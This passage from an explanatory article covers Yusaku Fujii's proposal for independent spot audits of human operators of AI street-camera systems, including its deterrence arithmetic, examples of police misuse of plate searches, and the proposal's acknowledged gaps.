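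In July 2025 Google moved location records from its own servers to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer the kind of warrant used in Chatrie. The change protects users from a search of everyone near a crime scene, but it removes a method that helped solve the robbery in that case.

### Spot audits

*Who watches the AI watching your street?* (Zorz, 2026) describes a proposal by Yusaku Fujii, a professor at Gunma University in Japan, to check what operators do with the software's output. Fujii imagines streets with enough cameras to follow people continuously. Before any output left the system, the operator would have to state which cameras and times it covered and what it was for. An independent body, the Recorder, would check this statement against the rules and store its decision in a record that is hard to alter. The Recorder would never see the footage, so the check wouldn't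 increase the number of people who can watch it.

It also can't verify the statement. An operator could claim to be looking for a missing child and follow an adult instead. Unannounced audits are meant to catch this by comparing the statement with what left the system. An operator caught lying could face administrative penalties, prosecution and public disclosure.

Fujii's condition for deterrence is that misuse should cost more than it gains:

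chance of being caught × penalty > benefit of misuse

If auditors check 1% of outputs at random and recognise every misuse, someone who misuses the system once has a 1% chance of being caught. To deter them, the penalty has to be more than 100 times the benefit. Someone who does it 300 times, like the Florida deputy who searched for a woman he wanted to date, has a 95% chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Spot audits therefore work much better against persistent stalking than against a single look at an ex-partner's street.

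The main improvement over US practice, where police departments review their own logs, is that the auditor is independent. Virginia law already requires audits and limits plate searches to suspected crimes, missing or endangered people and certain alerts. Yet Norfolk officers had entered reasons such as a stolen pet and "protestor identification", according to Crow's Nest's *Norfolk police misused Flock camera system* (2026), which summarises The Virginian-Pilot's report on the appeal. Some of these searches may have predated the law, and stealing a pet is a crime, but an outside auditor should at least have questioned the second reason.

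Fujii acknowledges gaps in the proposal. Someone who gets around the system's firewall leaves no record to audit, and the operators could gain influence over the Recorder. If a city adopts discriminatory rules, the Recorder may enforce them faithfully. Fujii hasn't named an existing institution that could do the job.

It is also unclear whether residents would accept such streets. Fujii counts people as accepting the cameras only if they say so, give a reason such as having benefited or suffered no harm, and don't change their routes, what they say or whether they attend assemblies. In an earlier experiment with 11 cameras on streetlight poles in an area of 2,218 households, residents gave positive opinions, but nobody measured whether they had changed their routes home.
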